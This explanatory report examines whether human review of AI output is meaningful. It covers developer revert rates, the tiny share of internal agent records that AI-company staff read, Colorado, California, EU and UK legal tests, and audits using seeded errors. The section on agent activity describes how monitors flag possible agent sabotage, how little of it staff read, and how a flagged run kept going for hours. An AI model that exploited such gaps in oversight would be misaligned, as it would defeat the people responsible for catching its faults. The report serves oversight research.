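The best evidence that people can handle more AI work without visible damage comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

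This differs from what Huang found in the courts, where a surge in cases seems to have lowered the catch rate. The evidence also comes from ordinary work, with real code and people who had to live with the results. A judge who approves a search may never learn that it found nothing, but a company notices quickly when its product stops working. If review had collapsed and the AI's code had been full of obvious faults, reverts should therefore have increased.

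But a revert is similar to a successful appeal. Someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. The revert rate is therefore the share of changes that are faulty, multiplied by the share of faults that someone notices and the share of noticed faults that end in a revert. These invented figures show how it can stay level while quality falls:

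| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 50 (5%) | 160 (8%) |
| Faults that someone notices | 20 (40%) | 40 (25%) |
| Changes reverted, half of those noticed | 10 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Faults that nobody notices | 30 | 120 |

Developers might notice a smaller share of faults because they have less time or understand less of the code. They might also prefer to have the AI write a quick repair rather than revert the change. Some problems, such as security weaknesses or code that is hard to maintain, can stay hidden for years.

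None of this shows that quality fell at the company. But even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, twice as many changes would mean twice as many faulty ones. A company could find out more by having experienced developers examine random samples of accepted changes from before and after the increase, without knowing which period each change came from.

### How much agent activity staff at AI companies read

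AI companies use large numbers of agents for their own research and programming. Anthropic had about 30,000 at work at any one time in August 2026. Other AI systems monitor most of what these agents do and flag suspicious behaviour, and staff read a selection of the flagged cases.

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety company Apollo Research, used the companies' own publications to calculate what share of the agents' records staff read. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding agents' records went to people for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, so the total is about 50 to 100 million a week. Staff read about 50 of the flagged records each week, or about one in every one to two million records overall.

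These figures count only dedicated safety review, so they leave out engineers who read an agent's code before using it. The Anthropic figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform. People may therefore see work that the figures don't count as reviewed, although an engineer checking whether code works may not be looking for signs of sabotage.

Reviewing a tiny share of the records can be enough if the monitors select the right ones. The overall catch rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If the monitors flag 90 percent of serious problems, later filtering passes on 80 percent of those, and the staff recognise 70 percent of what they receive, the staff catch about 50 percent of serious problems. Reading more carefully could raise this to 72 percent at most.

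The staff could also fall behind in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 flags. Staff who read 50 a week would need almost two years to get through them, though a company would presumably assign more people. Even when someone reads a flag promptly, the agent can keep running. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

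Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested their monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. The researchers propose planting flawed code and other known problems in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

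## Showing that a review was real: legal tests and an audit

Employers, lenders and others who use AI in Colorado will soon have a legal reason to collect evidence about how their staff review its output. In November 2026 the state's attorney general adopted rules that treat a score the decision-maker saw as an influence on the decision, unless the company can show otherwise.

### Colorado's presumption

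The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, together with the law they implement. That law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that loan servicing and debt collection count as financial services.

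The law applies only when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which means that its output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome. A company might hope to avoid the law by pointing out that a person made the final decision. Rule 6.2 makes that harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. The presumption applies to "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person that the company reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". The company can rebut it with evidence about the person who decided:

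- They made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information" other than the AI's output.
- They had as much time as was "reasonably necessary" for this.
- They had enough expertise in the subject and the authority to judge the case for themselves.

The company can also point out that its decision went against the output.

In an example from Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

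The draft accompanying the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) applied the presumption only if the output was also consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) objected to this condition in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argues that the condition "conflates correlation with causation" because it would also be met when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion.

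A decision's agreement with a recommendation is poor evidence that the recommendation influenced it. The Wisconsin bail judge reached the recommended result in about 70 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation. But someone has to bear the burden of proof, and the company, unlike the rejected applicant, has the records. In Staney's account of the adopted rule, one way to rebut the presumption is to show that the outcome differed from the output. A company whose decision matched the score therefore still has to prove that the review was independent.

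The department had considered two versions of the test. Under the stricter one, an output was negligible only if its impact was trifling, and a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Under the other, an output was negligible if it was not a substantial factor. According to Crenshaw, the department had chosen the second version by October.

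The stricter version listed better evidence. A judgment recorded in advance can distinguish agreement from deference, whereas time, authority and other reading material only make independent judgment possible. The analysts in the coin-flip trial had all three, but their agent's preference still determined about 72 percent of their choices. A Colorado company can still record judgments in advance, and the records would presumably help it.

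A rejected applicant can also ask for a person to review the decision. Staney reports that the company has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and that AI "may not assist" in it. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft required a reviewer who had the authority to change the result and who, "whenever feasible", was not the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. These reviews are close to appeals, so their overturn rates will have the same selection problem.

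The rules may have little effect at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. Enforcement has also been on hold since April 2026, when a federal court granted a stay because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The legislature has since replaced the law that xAI challenged, and the National Law Review expects the replacement to make many of xAI's claims moot. According to Staney, the hold will end two weeks after the judge rules.

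### California, the EU and the UK

California's rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer tools. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A company avoids them if the person reviewing the tool's output knows how to interpret it, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a manager studies the whole file and gives the score a lot of weight, the tool could therefore fall outside California's rules but still be covered by Colorado's.

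The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid this rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

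The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

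After *SCHUFA*, outcome records matter as evidence. A bank can show that credit scores don't determine its decisions if it often lends to people with poor scores. If it almost never does, showing this will be harder, even if its staff read every file and honestly agree with the scores. The bank would then need some evidence of what its staff decide without the scores.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how companies design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company could show compliance with design documents, instructions,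 training records and a working override. This evidence would prove that a reviewer could reject an output, but not that the reviewer would notice an error.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies this test to hiring software in its guidance. The person involved should have the training to disagree with the tool and the power to overturn its recommendations, and should not give them disproportionate weight. When several candidates have similar qualifications, a person should choose whom to interview. Helping to design the scoring model does not count as meaningful involvement, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular applicant.

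| Law | Question | Evidence that would help a company |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Did the output materially influence the decision? | Other material reviewed, enough time, authority, expertise, a decision against the output |
| California | Did the tool substantially replace human decision-making? | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses other information and can change the decision |
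| EU data protection law | Was the decision solely automated? | A reviewer with authority and competence, and outcomes that do not simply follow the score |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can people effectively oversee the system? | Design documents, instructions, training, a working override |
| UK | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Training to disagree, power to overturn, no disproportionate weight on the tool |

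A company could produce everything in the last column even if its reviewers missed nine out of ten wrong outputs. It has to measure the catch rate to find out how many they miss.

### How to run an audit

Suppose a lender's AI recommends whether to approve each loan application. Staff review 20,000 recommendations a year and override 300 of them, an overturn rate of 1.5 percent. The lender wants to know whether the rate is low because the AI is reliable or because staff miss its mistakes.

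The lender has to **define a wrong recommendation** before it looks at any cases. It could count as wrong any recommendation that conflicts with its written criteria, given the documents in the file. This test doesn't depend on whether the borrower later repays, because some sound loans fail.

To estimate the **error share, *e***, the lender draws a random sample of 400 from all the AI's recommendations, including those nobody questioned. Two experienced employees separately decide each application again, and a third settles disagreements. None of them sees the AI's recommendation or the original reviewer's decision, since either could anchor them. They find that 40 of the recommendations, or 10 percent, were wrong.

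The panel's own mistakes matter most when the AI is rarely wrong. If only 2 percent of recommendations are wrong and the panel misjudges 3 percent of all cases, the measured error share will be almost 5 percent. The lender should have the panel recheck every case it marked wrong and a sample of those it marked correct.

The lender estimates the catch rate, *d*, with seeded errors. It takes old applications, changes the names and attaches a wrong recommendation to each. It mixes 100 of these into the normal queue over several months and makes sure no decision on them takes effect. Staff override 30, so the measured catch rate is 30 percent.

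**Seeded correct cases provide an estimate of the false-overturn rate, *f*.** The lender also plants 300 old applications whose recommendations the panel has confirmed. Staff override three of them, or 1 percent. Without these cases, staff who rejected recommendations at random would get credit for the seeded errors they happened to catch.

| Quantity | Sample | Result | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
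|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error share, *e* | 400 recommendations decided again | 40 wrong | 10% | 7 to 13% |
| Catch rate, *d* | 100 seeded errors | 30 overturned | 30% | 22 to 40% |
| False-overturn rate, *f* | 300 seeded correct cases | 3 overturned | 1% | 0.3 to 2.9% |

**Predict the overturn rate and compare it with the record.** The formula gives:

**0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039**

If the three estimates describe ordinary work, staff would override about 3.9 percent of recommendations. Given sampling error, the true figure could be between about 2.3 and 5.5 percent. The recorded rate of 1.5 percent is below that range, so at least one estimate does not describe ordinary work.

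The blind sample can help the lender find out which one. The lender can look up what staff did when they first reviewed those 400 applications in the normal way. They had overridden four of the 40 wrong recommendations and two of the 360 correct ones. Staff therefore caught about 10 percent of real errors, far below the 30 percent they caught of seeded ones.

In every 1,000 recommendations, staff therefore correct about 10 of the 100 errors and introduce about five new ones, a net reduction of only about 5 percent. The review still has some substance, because staff are much more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

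The lender still needs seeded errors, because a blind sample contains few real ones when the AI is rarely wrong. If 1 percent of recommendations were wrong, employees would have to decide 10,000 applications again to find 100 errors.

### Why real errors can be harder to catch than planted ones

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to analyse this gap, developed for software in which one AI writes code and another checks it. Let *b* be the chance that the first system makes an error on a particular case, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets through is:

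**average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t***

The covariance is positive when the checker tends to miss errors on the same cases where the first system tends to make them. Multiplying the first system's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate then underestimates how many errors get through.

Suppose half of the lender's files are easy and half are hard, perhaps because the applicant is self-employed and has irregular income.

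| Per 1,000 recommendations | Easy files | Hard files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

If the lender planted 50 errors in easy files and 50 in hard ones, staff would catch about 27 in the easy files and three in the hard ones, or 30 in all. But nine in ten of the AI's real errors are in hard files, where staff catch almost none. Multiplying the average error rate (10 percent) by the average miss rate (70 percent) gives an estimate that 7 percent of recommendations are errors that get through. The true figure is 9 percent, and the two-point difference is the covariance between the error rate and the miss rate.

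Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently seeded ones. Here the ratio is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the checker and the system tend to fail together, but it could also mean only that the seeded errors were too obvious. In either case, the lender should take its seeded errors from mistakes the AI has made.

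Ghanem adds that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. Showing staff the verdict first can therefore raise the ratio even when they would not have independently found the same files hard.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A small test can expose very poor review. Suppose staff catch none of 30 seeded errors. If their true catch rate is *d*, the chance of this is (1 − *d*)^30. That chance is about 5 percent when *d* is 9.5 percent, and lower when *d* is higher, so the lender can be 95 percent confident that the catch rate is below about 10 percent. For any test with no catches, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors.

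| Seeded errors, none caught | Catch rate is below, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By the same arithmetic, a team that catches all 30 probably has a catch rate above 90 percent. Results between these extremes need larger samples to give a precise estimate. If staff catch 9 of 30, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 48 percent.

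Ten seeded errors per person are too few to judge individuals, since someone who misses all ten could still catch 25 percent of errors in the long run. Team results can also mislead if one person reviewed most of the seeded errors, so the lender should spread them across staff and times of day.

The audit takes less time than the review it checks. If each blind decision takes 15 minutes, two people need 200 hours in total to decide 400 files each, while reviewing 20,000 recommendations at four minutes each takes more than 1,300 hours. A small employer that fills ten jobs a year will never have enough cases for an audit, but Colorado's law applies regardless of size, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. A software vendor could estimate the error share for all its customers together if they use the tool in similar ways, but each customer's reviewers would still have their own catch rate.

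### Override quotas

Once overrides count as evidence of real review, a company may be tempted to require a quota of them. In Colorado, a decision against the AI's output helps rebut the presumption, and after *SCHUFA*, a bank benefits from showing that it sometimes ignores the score.

Suppose the lender tells its staff to override 5 percent of recommendations instead of 1.5 percent. They already override the ones they doubt, so they choose the additional 35 per 1,000 more or less at random. About three of these will be wrong and 32 will be correct. The new override rate looks better to a regulator, but the lender makes about 29 more mistakes per 1,000 applications.

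A target for the catch rate avoids this only if the lender also tracks the false-overturn rate, which would rise from about 0.6 to 4 percent in this example. The results should also come from people who don't benefit from a good score. The veterans' board's own staff produced its accuracy rate, which was higher when they reported fewer errors.

### Reviewers who learn to spot planted cases

Staff may recognize a test file because its name is odd, its dates are old or a colleague has mentioned it. They will then read that file carefully and go on approving the others. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands limited this risk by changing the text of a single ordinary prompt in each session.

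The lender can tell staff that tests take place but not when, use each planted case only a few times, and base the planted errors on errors from recent work. It can also ask staff afterwards which files they think were planted. If they guess no better than chance, staff recognizing the planted files is probably not a serious problem.

The formula provides another check. If the catch rate for real errors rises from 10 to 40 percent while the error share stays at 10 percent, the overturn rate should rise by three percentage points. If staff start catching many more seeded errors but their recorded overturn rate hardly moves, they have probably learned to recognise the tests. Alternatively, the AI may have improved, which a new blind sample would reveal.

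Managers can game the test too. They may plant obvious errors to get a high catch rate to show a regulator, or subtle ones to create an excuse for removing the reviewers. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors.

### Padded review times

Colorado's reference to the time "reasonably necessary" gives companies a reason to log how long each review takes, and staff a reason to leave files open while they do something else. A long logged time is therefore little evidence of careful reading, as with the Utah warrant logs. Software records of which documents a reviewer opened are similarly weak evidence, because a reviewer can click through them all without reading them.

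Time logs are still useful for finding reviews that were impossibly short, and they are more informative when compared with the share of seeded errors that staff catch. If staff catch 40 percent of seeded errors in both five-minute and one-minute reviews, they are probably not spending the extra time on checking.

### Decisions without a correct answer

Many decisions that these laws cover have no single right answer. A blind panel cannot determine, for example, which of two good candidates an employer should have interviewed. If two experienced recruiters working separately choose different candidates in 30 percent of cases, a 30 percent "error share" for the AI could consist entirely of reasonable disagreement.

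An audit can still cover clear mistakes in such cases. The software may have overlooked a required licence, confused two people with the same name or counted parental leave as unemployment. An employer can plant errors like these and measure how many its recruiters catch. That catch rate covers only factual mistakes and should not be taken as a measure of the recruiters' general judgment.

For the remaining choices, an employer can measure the AI's influence on recruiters by hiding its ranking from them in a random sample of vacancies, much as the bail trials hid the risk score. If recruiters pick the AI's top-ranked candidate 50 percent of the time without seeing the ranking and 85 percent with it, the ranking changes at least 35 percent of their choices. This would also be good evidence on the question in Colorado's law, although it describes recruiters' overall behaviour and cannot prove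 what happened to any one applicant.

A ranking's large influence on recruiters is not necessarily bad, since the ranking may be fairer or more consistent than they are. But an employer that relies on its recruiters' independent judgment to satisfy the law cannot let the software make most of the close decisions. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests that algorithms are less suitable the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition. The ICO likewise wants a person to choose between similarly qualified candidates. An audit is least able to show whether the person chose well in these decisions.
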